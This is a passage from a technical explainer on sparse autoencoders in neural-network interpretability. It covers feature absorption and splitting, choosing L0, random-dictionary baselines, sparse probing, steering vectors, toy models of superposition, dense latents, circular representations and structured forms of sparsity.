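An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs share roughly 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical token. AbsTopK raises this to about 31. SAEs with the five-step encoder agree almost perfectly on synthetic data, but on the language model they share only about 22, even though their reconstruction error is the lowest. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimization, because a more expressive encoder should be able to find the same codes.

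But the synthetic data were easy in ways that real activations may not be. The codes were sparse, the dictionary had the correct size, and 40 active concepts is far below the roughly 180 at which basis pursuit starts to fail for this many random directions in this many dimensions. Half of the strengths were negative, which put TopK at a disadvantage. The results on Pythia could mean that training gets stuck, as Nelson and colleagues suggest, or that the activations have no single best sparse code with 40 latents, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

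### Absorption and splitting

Even if different seeds produced the same latents, those latents could be wrong, because a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the correct one. Let w₁ be the direction for animals and w₂ the direction for cats, and suppose they are perpendicular. Then h = w₁ for a text about animals in general, and h = w₁ + w₂ for a text about a cat, because every cat is an animal.

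With the correct dictionary, the cat text needs two latents at strength 1, so the absolute values add up to 2. If the merged direction d = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 replaces w₂, the cat text needs only this latent, at strength 1.41. The other animal texts still need w₁ at strength 1, and the reconstruction is perfect for every text. The wrong dictionary therefore has a lower loss for any positive λ.

A one-pass encoder can implement this solution. The probe w₁ − w₂ gives 1 on general animal texts and 0 on cat texts, while the probe √2·w₂ gives 0 on general animal texts and 1.41 on cat texts. The first latent looks like a latent for animals but doesn't activate on cat texts. Interpretability researchers call this *absorption*, since the latent for cats has absorbed part of the concept of animals. Absorption is easy to miss because the texts that activate the animal latent are all about animals.

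Absorption can also be partial. If animals have strength 1 and cats 0.7, the animal latent stays active at 0.3 and the merged latent has strength 0.99. Their total is 1.29, compared with 1.7 for the correct dictionary. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but merging frees one of its k latents to represent another concept, which lowers the reconstruction error if the text contains more than k concepts.

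*Splitting* follows from the same arithmetic and needs no hierarchy. A French text about a cat needs two active latents if the dictionary has separate directions for cats and French, but only one if it has a direction for "cat in French". Representing 100 animals and 10 languages separately takes 110 latents, while representing every combination takes 1,000. A larger SAE has more room for combinations, so increasing its size can divide old concepts as well as reveal new ones. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which a second SAE decomposed some of the first SAE's latents into combinations of others, as one would expect if those latents stood for several concepts.

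### A wrong number of active latents

If L0 is too low, an SAE has too few active latents to represent every concept in a text, and it can reduce the error by mixing correlated concepts. Suppose concept 1 is present in 40% of texts and no latent is available for concept 2, which is present at strength 1 in 50% of the texts with concept 1 and 20% of the others. The best constant estimate of concept 2's strength has a mean squared error of 0.218, the variance of that strength. The SAE can reduce this error to 0.196 by adding 0.2w₂ to every reconstruction and using w₁ + 0.3w₂ as the direction for concept 1, but the latent for concept 1 then contains part of concept 2. If concept 2 were less common in texts with concept 1 than in the others, the component added to concept 1's direction would be negative.

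Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in SAEs trained on synthetic data with five concepts, of which an average of two were active at a time. The concepts had perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions, so they did not interfere with each other. One concept was correlated with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five directions correctly. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for those four concepts also contained part of the first concept's direction, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. These added components were negative when the correlations were negative.

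In a larger test with 50 concepts, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which would make the correct dictionary look worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it.

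Setting L0 too high also mixed concepts but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. Starting at an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 during training led to the correct dictionary, but starting at 2 and raising it to 11 left many latents wrong. So when the right value is unknown, it seems safer to start too high.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose L0 by measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of learned directions. Mixing gives latents shared components, which raises this average. In the synthetic tests, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the value chosen this way matched the best performance on probing tasks, and they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. But the concept directions in the tests described here were perpendicular. If a network gives cats and lynxes similar directions, a dictionary with less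 overlap is not necessarily more accurate.

### Independence between image patches

A vision model divides an image into patches and produces an activation vector for each. The SAE loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling them doesn't change it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) points out that this amounts to treating the concepts in neighbouring patches as independent.

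In the vision model DINOv2, neighbouring patches explained more of the variation in a patch's activations than the same number of patches drawn at random from the same image. An SAE that ignores this can use different latents for different parts of one object, and its latent for grass may fail to activate on some patches in the middle of a lawn.

To correct for this, Mencattini and colleagues write each patch's code as a smooth part, which should resemble its neighbours' smooth parts, and a local part for edges and small objects. Two extra loss terms enforce the difference. The modified SAE recovered synthetic concepts better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings, but the synthetic data also consisted of smooth and local parts, so this test favored the new design. On DINOv2, the modified SAE's latents matched concepts better and covered whole regions more often, but its reconstruction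 was worse, mostly in fine detail.

These results concern dependence between patches. Concepts that occur together in the same activation vector, like cats and animals, would need a different correction.

### Comparing SAEs with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs with good scores have found the right concepts. They began with 3,200 random concept directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 concepts active per input, and gave each SAE the correct L0 and number of latents. When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. JumpReLU and a third design did about as badly, while the TopK SAE matched 99.9% of the directions.

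When concept frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, the explained variance was about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Korznikov and colleagues describe the setting with equal frequencies as the simplest case, but its codes are hard to recover. For random directions of this number and dimension, the critical formula for non-negative basis pursuit gives a limit of about 16 active concepts. Most inputs had more, so even a sparse decoder with the true dictionary would often have failed. TopK's success shows that the directions could still be learned. The experiment is good evidence that high explained variance does not imply correct directions, but weaker evidence about how SAEs perform on easier problems.

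For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- *Frozen Decoder*: the dictionary stays random, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- *Soft-Frozen Decoder*: each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- *Frozen Encoder*: the encoder's probes stay random, while the thresholds and dictionary learn.

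The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens and had 73,728 latents for the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma-2-2B layer. At an L0 of 160, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and about 60% for the other two.

On an interpretability test like the one O'Neill and colleagues used, prediction accuracy was 0.90 for a trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for its soft-frozen version. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

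Another test edited latents to change facts, for instance by replacing the country latents of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo" without changing the language spoken in Paris. The trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, the frozen decoder 0.57 to 0.62, and the soft-frozen version up to 0.78.

The soft-frozen SAE can still learn directions partly aligned with concepts, so its good scores do not show that learning directions is unnecessary. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept direction, but a latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can reach a cosine of 0.6 with the concept direction. That is ample for a readout when interference is small. The frozen decoder is a stricter control, and it did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Even then, the encoder could learn when each latent should be active, which may explain why many latents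 remained useful.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs. The results support that criticism, because if a random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained SAE on a test, the test provides little evidence that the learned directions are correct.

### Probes limited to a few latents or neurons

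*Sparse probing* tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a named concept. Researchers choose the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a linear probe on those latents alone. Korznikov and colleagues found that a probe on the best single latent of a trained BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 225 had an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The SAE with a frozen decoder also reached 0.70, and the one with a frozen encoder reached 0.65. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

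Sparse probing accuracy did not track agreement between seeds either. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, all four SAEs scored between 0.906 and 0.909, although their overlaps ranged from 0.375 to 0.631.

Absorption and splitting also affect these probes. If 10% of animal texts are about cats and the cat latent has absorbed "animal", the animal latent misses that 10%. A probe that uses both latents finds all the animal texts. So if adding a few latents improves a probe a lot, the SAE may have divided the concept.

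Researchers also restrict probes to a few neurons, which assumes that the concept direction is close to the neuron axes. In the earlier example with 4,000 dimensions and 10 active concepts, a full probe had a signal 20 times as large as the typical interference. If a concept's direction is spread evenly over all the neurons and the probe can use only j of them, the ratio of signal to interference falls to 20√(j/4,000), which is about 0.3 for one neuron and 2 for 40. So a probe on a few neurons can fail even when the layer represents the concept clearly and few concepts are active.

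Work on whether SAEs help with probing has been discouraging. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study of sparse probing by Kantamneni and co-authors as evidence that SAEs generalize poorly across tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite it for the finding that SAEs with a low L0 do worse, and suggest mixing as the reason. If they are right, some of the poor results come from setting L0 too low. But even with a better L0, SAEs would be at a disadvantage when the concept is known and labelled examples are available, because a probe can learn directly from h, while an SAE code has usually lost some of the information in h.

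SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody has named the concept. As Shi and colleagues note, a supervised probe tests a property chosen beforehand, whereas an SAE learns from unlabelled data. Early SAEs on small language models, for example, found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Such a latent can be useful without being a true concept axis. If it suggests that a model represents DNA, researchers can test the idea with an ordinary probe on texts with and without DNA. Seed disagreement matters less here, because a second SAE with different latents may simply give researchers more ideas to test. But because seeds disagree, the absence of a latent is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

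### Decomposing steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to a layer's activations to change what the model does. They often compute it as the difference between average activations on two sets of texts. Such a vector does not fit the assumptions of an SAE's encoder, so passing it through the SAE and looking at the active latents may not show what it does.

Suppose the vector is v = w₁ − w₂, where w₁ is the direction for "woman" and w₂ the direction for "man", and the two are perpendicular. Its code should be (1, −1). An SAE with non-negative latents gives (1, 0), so its reconstruction is w₁, which is missing half of v's squared length. The decomposition shows that v adds "woman" but not that it also removes "man".

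The constant b causes a second problem. It cancels in the difference because both averages include it, but the encoder subtracts it anyway. If b is much longer than v, the readings mostly reflect −b.

Encoding the two sets of texts separately and subtracting their average codes avoids both problems, but the result may not be sparse. If each set contains 50 texts and each text activates 40 latents, up to 4,000 latents can appear in the difference. Absorption can also make the difference misleading. In the earlier example, moving from general animal texts to cat texts lowers the animal latent from 1 to 0, although cat texts are just as much about animals.

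Signed latents would allow a code of (1, −1), but the meaning of a negative coefficient depends on the text. Adding −w₂ cancels the concept "man" in a text about a man, but in a text without one it gives "man" a strength of −1, which no ordinary text has if strengths cannot be negative.

Wieciech and colleagues trained SAEs in which a latent can be positive or negative, so that one latent could cover both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". On activations from two language models, an SAE of this kind with 16,384 latents explained about as much variance as a non-negative SAE with 32,768, and far fewer of its latents were inactive on all inputs. In interventions, a signed latent worked as a control in both directions, while a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative latents did not. But reviewers who didn't know which SAE a latent came from rarely found that its two sides had opposite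 meanings they could name. A negative coefficient on a latent for "pressure too high" therefore doesn't necessarily mean "pressure too low".

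## Whether concepts in trained networks are sparse

A sparse autoencoder produces sparse codes by design, so their sparsity isn't evidence that the network's own concepts are sparse. The case for sparsity in neural networks began with small networks in which researchers had made the input concepts sparse.

### The toy models of 2022

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small autoencoders to pass N synthetic concepts through m dimensions. Each coordinate of z is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes h = Wz and then estimates z with the same matrix:

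ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises the average of ∑ᵢ Iᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets the cost of an error on concept i.

A network with two dimensions for five concepts of different importance kept more of them when they were more often zero. When the concepts were never zero, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never kept more concepts than it had dimensions, however sparse the inputs were.

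We can calculate where sharing begins in the smallest case, with two concepts and one dimension. Let each concept be non-zero with probability p, and let the second have importance r compared with 1 for the first. If the network stores only the first concept and always guesses the average for the second, the expected loss is r(p/3 − p²/4). If the two share the dimension with directions 1 and −1, the ReLU removes the interference unless both are active, and the expected loss is (1 + r)p²/6. Sharing is better when

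p < 4r/(2 + 5r).

The limit is 0.57 when the two concepts are equally important and 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important as the first. Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that trained networks also switch abruptly between these arrangements.

In larger networks with equally important concepts, the directions formed small groups, each in a subspace perpendicular to the others. The groups included opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Their shapes also depended on how often the concepts occurred. When one of the five concepts in a pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure about this geometry, which they suspected was partly peculiar to their toy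 model.

The toy model differs from compressed sensing in four ways. It has to decode with a single layer, whereas compressed sensing solves an optimisation problem. The toy model measures sparsity by the probability that a coordinate is zero, not by the number of non-zero coordinates. It also learns W, and often ignores some concepts to make others easier to recover, whereas compressed sensing requires a W that works well for all sparse vectors. Its concepts differ in importance, so it may give up accuracy on the less important ones.

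Because the density p is fixed, the expected number of active concepts, Np, grows with the total number of concepts, N. Compressed sensing then requires at least a constant times Np ln(1/p) dimensions, so N can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, m. With 4,000 dimensions, p = 0.00001 and the constant set to one, the limit is about 35 million concepts.

### What sparse inputs can and cannot show

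The toy model is a controlled experiment in which only the data change, and superposition appears when the data become sparse. The researchers also know that the sparse description is correct, because they chose the concepts. Elhage and colleagues call this description the "ground truth" of the model, in contrast to an interpretation added afterwards.

For the same reason, the experiment cannot show that the concepts in a language model are sparse. It supports the claim that training can produce superposition if concepts are sparse and there are too few dimensions. Finding overlapping directions in a real network does not establish that its concepts are sparse, because other causes could produce the same overlap.

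Elhage and colleagues looked for indirect support. In the image network InceptionV1, later layers have more polysemantic neurons and detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. This fits the prediction that rarer concepts lead to more superposition. The evidence is weak, though, because neurons are also polysemantic when concept directions are perpendicular but rotated relative to the neurons.

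### Overlap that comes from correlation

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a different cause of overlap. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on Wikipedia text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in 20 lines or paragraphs, so the concepts are known but their correlations come from real text.

Suppose that "December" and "Christmas" always occur together and share one dimension, each with the direction 0.71. When both are present, h = 1.41, and multiplying by 0.71 gives a reading of 1 for each word. Half of each reading comes from the other word, so interference helps here. The weights are also smaller, since the squared lengths of the directions add up to 1 instead of the 2 needed for two unit directions. In general, filtering out interference with a ReLU requires directions of about unit length, with a total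 squared length of about N, while a projection that exploits correlations needs a total of only m. Training with *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared weights, therefore favours exploiting correlations.

If only "December" is present, both words get a reading of 0.5, which is wrong for both. Prieto and colleagues found a similar effect with words related to the Beatles. In normal text, the autoencoder explained over half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames, but it explained almost none when one of these words was the only active input. Decoding such a word depends on the presence of the words that usually appear with it, as in the earlier case of "Christmas in July".

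In a layer of 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. Elhage and colleagues had found that toy models tend to give correlated concepts perpendicular directions when there is enough room. With less room, the models placed the concepts side by side and eventually merged them into one direction. In both papers, the geometry therefore depends on how tightly the layer compresses the data.

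Concept vectors don't need to be sparse for this kind of overlap. If they lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, a linear decoder can recover them even when every coordinate is non-zero, as we saw for vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. But real text only partly fits this description. In the 800-dimensional autoencoder, Prieto and colleagues classified 522 words, the most frequent ones, as readable by a linear decoder and 4,073 as readable only by a nonlinear one, so the network still relied on the ReLU for most of the words it stored.

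### Evidence for additivity

Klindt and colleagues added an image network's activation vectors for an elephant and a pink ball, as described earlier. They also tested additivity on photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. In another test, they subtracted the vector for a ball from the vector for a pink ball, added the vector for an elephant, and got approximately the vector for a pink elephant.

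The baseline was the cosine similarity between the vectors for the two separate pictures, which is easy to beat. Suppose that every activation vector contains a common part of length 1 and an individual part of length 1, with all parts perpendicular. Two such vectors have a cosine of 0.5. Their sum has a cosine of 0.58 even with the vector for a third, unrelated picture, because adding the vectors strengthens the common part. If the third vector instead contained the common part and both individual parts, the cosine would be 0.94. A comparison with sums of unrelated pictures would therefore have been a stricter test. Still, raw pixels did not look additive against the same baseline, which suggests the result isn't just an artefact.

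Even perfect additivity would not show that concepts are sparse, because a linear map preserves sums of dense vectors just as well as sums of sparse ones. Klindt and colleagues argue for sparsity separately, on the grounds that any image contains only a few of all possible objects.

### Evidence for few active concepts

Elhage and colleagues similarly argue that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and that some people language models have learned to represent are mentioned less than once per million words. This makes it plausible that individual concepts are rarely active. Whether few are active at once also depends on the total number of concepts.

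Olah's estimate for Claude implies over 1.3 billion concepts. If each were active on one token in a million, an average token would have 1,300 active concepts. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, basis pursuit with random directions could decode only about 160. If each were active on one token in 10 million, the average would be 130 and decoding could work. Knowing that each concept is very rare is therefore not enough to tell whether decoding could work, and nobody has measured how often the undiscovered concepts are active.

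Human judgements offer some indirect evidence. In a word intrusion task, people see several words that score highly on one coordinate and try to pick out an added word that does not. Klindt and colleagues cite earlier studies of word embeddings that used this task. In one, accuracy rose from 57% on the original coordinates to 71% on sparse ones. In another, it rose from 46% on coordinates from a standard matrix decomposition to 92% on non-negative sparse ones. Sparse axes seem to match human categories better than dense ones. But people can find an axis meaningful even if the network does not use it as a unit, and the task does not measure how many concepts are active in a text.

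### Evidence that directions are spread out

The recovery guarantees also need directions that don't overlap too much, but evidence from real language models suggests that the directions of related concepts do. Prieto and colleagues cite two studies by Anthropic researchers in which the directions of related SAE latents cluster together. The SAEs may have caused this clustering by mixing the concepts, but the clusters match what the autoencoders trained on Wikipedia learned for known words.

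Clustering violates the classical conditions, but decoding can still work, as it does in the toy models, which also violate them. A pair of opposite directions has a coherence of 1 and a spark of 2, so the guarantees for signed vectors don't cover even a single active concept. Decoding works in this case because the strengths cannot be negative and the two concepts are seldom active together. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), some concepts in trained networks also share dimensions because they rarely or never occur together.

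Another toy model represented 20 concepts in 10 dimensions. The concepts formed two sets of ten, and those in each set were always active together. The model gave the concepts within each set almost perpendicular directions. An input that activates only one set therefore has almost no interference, even though directions from different sets overlap heavily. For ordinary text, only the directions of concepts that occur together need to be well spread, which is a weaker requirement than low coherence for the whole dictionary. Elhage and colleagues warn that such local arrangements are not enough to support claims about a model's safety, because those claims must also hold for unusual inputs.

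### Why dense data can have good sparse reconstructions

A large dictionary can reconstruct data that contain no sparse concepts. For example, the data could be an activation vector of Gaussian noise in 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary could be 73,728 random directions, the same size as the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. One way to reconstruct the vector is to divide the directions into 160 groups of about 460, then go through the groups in turn, choosing from each the direction that best matches what is left of the vector and subtracting its contribution.

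The best of 460 random directions has a squared cosine of about 0.004 with the remainder. Each step therefore removes about 0.4% of the remaining squared length. After 160 steps, 0.996¹⁶⁰ ≈ 53% is left, so a code with 160 non-negative latents has explained 47% of the noise. If we had fixed the 160 directions in advance, they would have explained only 7%. The rest comes from choosing a set of directions for each vector from a huge number of possible sets.

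For comparison, the SAEs with random dictionaries explained about 60% of the variance of real activations at the same number of active latents, and the fully trained SAE explained 85%. The noise calculation isn't an exact control for these figures. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes them easier to reconstruct than noise, but the SAEs choose their active latents with a one-pass encoder, which does this less well than a search.

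A better control would be to train the same SAE on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. These vectors have the same principal components but no sparse axes. If the SAE reconstructed the real activations no better than the Gaussian vectors, its reconstruction would provide no evidence of sparse concepts. If it reconstructed them better, the activations would have some structure beyond their covariance, but this could be something other than sparsity, such as clusters or curves.

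### Latents that are active on many tokens

SAEs usually contain some *dense latents*, which are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as latents active on more than 10% of tokens and examines whether they come from the training method or from the network's activations.

Researchers took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents, the dense latents reappeared. The results were the same with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. SAEs therefore don't produce dense latents on just any data, so the activations themselves must contain a dense part.

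Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE whose latents cannot be negative needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If each latent in a pair is active on half of all tokens, the quantity they represent is active on every token.

Sun and colleagues identified functions for many of these latents. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which is relevant to almost every prediction. In layer 25, some raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others affect how uncertain the model's next prediction is. Removing one pair of these reduced the uncertainty, but the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers held the layer's normalisation fixed, which suggests that the pair works through the normalisation.

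These latents show that not every concept is rare. Concept vectors can still be sparse if there are only a few such latents. But in an SAE with a fixed limit of 40 active latents, ten dense ones would take up a quarter of the limit on every token.

Some dense latents in the middle layers are harder to reconcile with the model h = Wz because they seem to stand for different concepts in different texts. One pair, for example, distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the activations along such directions and used a language model to judge which concept the resulting text matched. For the 11 pairs that responded most reliably, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the language model was given examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other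 texts. The directions may work like registers that hold the current topic. If so, a concept such as "casino" does not have one fixed direction, although only a few topics may be active at a time. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the directions have a fixed but abstract meaning that is hard to describe.

### Circles and curves

Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle needs two dimensions, which seems to contradict the idea that each concept has one direction. But Prieto and colleagues show that a circle can arise in two ways.

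In the Wikipedia data, "January" occurs more often with "December" and "February" than with "August". These correlations alone arrange the twelve months in a circle in the raw data, and an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions learned the same arrangement. Each month is still an ordinary concept with its own direction, but neighbouring months have similar directions, so the circle refutes only the assumption that directions are spread out evenly.

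The other kind appears in networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. No two numbers are correlated in the training data, so correlations cannot explain the circle. The network represents a number by the cosine and sine of an angle because it calculates with them. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions for these values and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they removed these directions instead, accuracy fell to 3%.

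They obtained similar results with a network trained to give the direction from one US city to another. Probes could predict each city's coordinates from its embedding, even for cities they weren't trained on. Latitude and longitude each have a direction in the embedding space, as h = Wz requires, but every city has both, so neither is sparse in this network. The same concepts could be sparse in a language model, since most text is not about a city's location.

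Correlation is a plausible explanation for days and months in language models, but Prieto and colleagues tested it only on their own small autoencoders. If the models instead store an angle, then concepts don't each have their own direction. The representation could still be sparse, because a text that mentions no day can have zeros on both axes.

A circle also shows how an SAE can misrepresent a continuous quantity. Suppose h is a point on a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ, and all angles are equally common. Both coordinates are non-zero at almost every angle. A dictionary of 12 directions spaced 30 degrees apart can explain 97.7% of the squared length with one active latent, since the nearest direction is never more than 15 degrees away. A hundred evenly spaced directions would explain 99.97%. The code is very sparse and the reconstruction almost perfect, but the dictionary has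 split one continuous quantity into 12 or 100 separate concepts.

The problem is worse for curved surfaces. *Spectral Superposition* cites the DNA model Evo 2, which arranges species on a curved surface according to their evolutionary relationships, and argues that treating such concepts as independent directions loses information. Two neighbouring species might activate different latents, and the code alone would not show that they are related. Halving the spacing between latents requires twice as many latents on a curve, four times as many on a surface, and about 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions. A larger SAE might therefore keep finding "new" concepts that are really smaller pieces of the same surface. Such surfaces are evidence against one direction per concept and against using a standard SAE to find concepts, but they don't show how many surfaces are active at once.

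### Activation that SAEs leave unexplained

The trained SAE that explained 85% of the variance left 15% unexplained. Interpretability researchers, including Shi and colleagues, call this remainder *dark matter*. If the remainder had no sparse description, sparse concepts would account for only part of the activation vector, and the strong hypothesis that Smith doubted would be false.

But an SAE could leave a large remainder even if the network were perfectly sparse. Suppose the network has a billion concepts with equal strengths and random directions, and the j-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/j. An SAE that correctly learned the 73,728 most common concepts would cover only 55% of the average activity. The other 45% would come from rarer concepts for which it has no latents.

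If this explanation is right, each doubling of the dictionary should explain about 3.3 percentage points more, provided there is enough training data to learn the rarer concepts. If the remainder stopped shrinking well before the data became insufficient, rare concepts could not explain it. The encoder might still be the cause, which researchers could check by searching for the best code with the same dictionary. The remainder would count against sparse concepts as a full description of the layer only if it persisted with both a larger dictionary and a better method of finding the code. Until both have been tried, unexplained activation mainly shows the limits of a particular SAE.

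### Sparsity with more structure

Researchers can respond to these cases by changing what counts as sparse. For dense latents, they can add a dense part to the model, so that h = Wz + Ud. The columns of U are a few directions that may all be active on every input. If we know U, we can remove its subspace from h and decode z from the rest. Removing 50 of 2,304 dimensions leaves most of the space intact, but it removes part of any sparse concept whose direction overlaps with that subspace.

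*Group sparsity* deals with concepts that need several dimensions. It divides the coordinates of z into groups and limits the number of active groups. The penalty is the sum of the lengths of the groups instead of the sum of absolute values. For a day represented by (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71), the ordinary penalty is 1 or 1.41, so it favours days that lie along an axis. The group penalty is 1 for both. But the axes within a group become arbitrary, because rotating them changes neither the penalty nor the reconstruction. Someone must also decide which coordinates belong together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point to recent work in which ordinary sparse coding helps find higher-dimensional concepts.

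*Hierarchical sparsity* arranges concepts in a tree and allows a concept to be active only if its parent is, so "cat" can be active only when "animal" is. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that networks organise information in such hierarchies, from coarse to fine. Their example is a latent for scientists that splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger SAE. They describe Matryoshka SAEs as a partial answer. In these SAEs, the first latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own before later ones add detail. The paper proposes a research programme and does not test whether such hierarchies describe language models well.

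Structure also reduces the number of dimensions needed, because it reduces the number of possible supports. In the proof for random projections, m has to be proportional to the sum of the logarithm of that number and k ln(12/δ), where δ is the permitted distortion. The table gives this sum for δ = 1/2.

| Allowed supports, for N = 1,000,000 and k = 100 | Logarithm of their number | Sum of both terms |
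|---|---|---|
| Any 100 concepts | 1,018 | 1,336 |
| Any 50 groups of two | 508 | 825 |
| A connected part of a binary tree that includes the root | At most 139 | At most 457 |

A tree would thus cut the number of dimensions to about a third, but only if the decoder knows the tree and the concepts fit it. Many concepts don't fit a tree. For example, a cat is both an animal and a pet, and a text about a cat can also be in French, which would activate a separate branch. The parents of an active concept also count towards k. The tree doesn't determine the direction for "cat" either, because any multiple of the direction for "animal" can be added to it if the coefficient of "animal" is adjusted to compensate, as the identifiability results showed.

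For curved concepts, we can replace each direction with a curve or surface. The activation vector becomes a sum of points, one from each active surface, and sparsity limits the number of active surfaces. An ordinary concept is the special case where the curve is a straight line through the origin. For decoding to work, different combinations of points must give clearly different sums, just as different sparse vectors must have clearly different projections. We must also strictly limit the dimension of the surfaces and how sharply they bend. Otherwise, a single complicated surface could pass through every activation vector in the data, and every network would count as having exactly one active concept.
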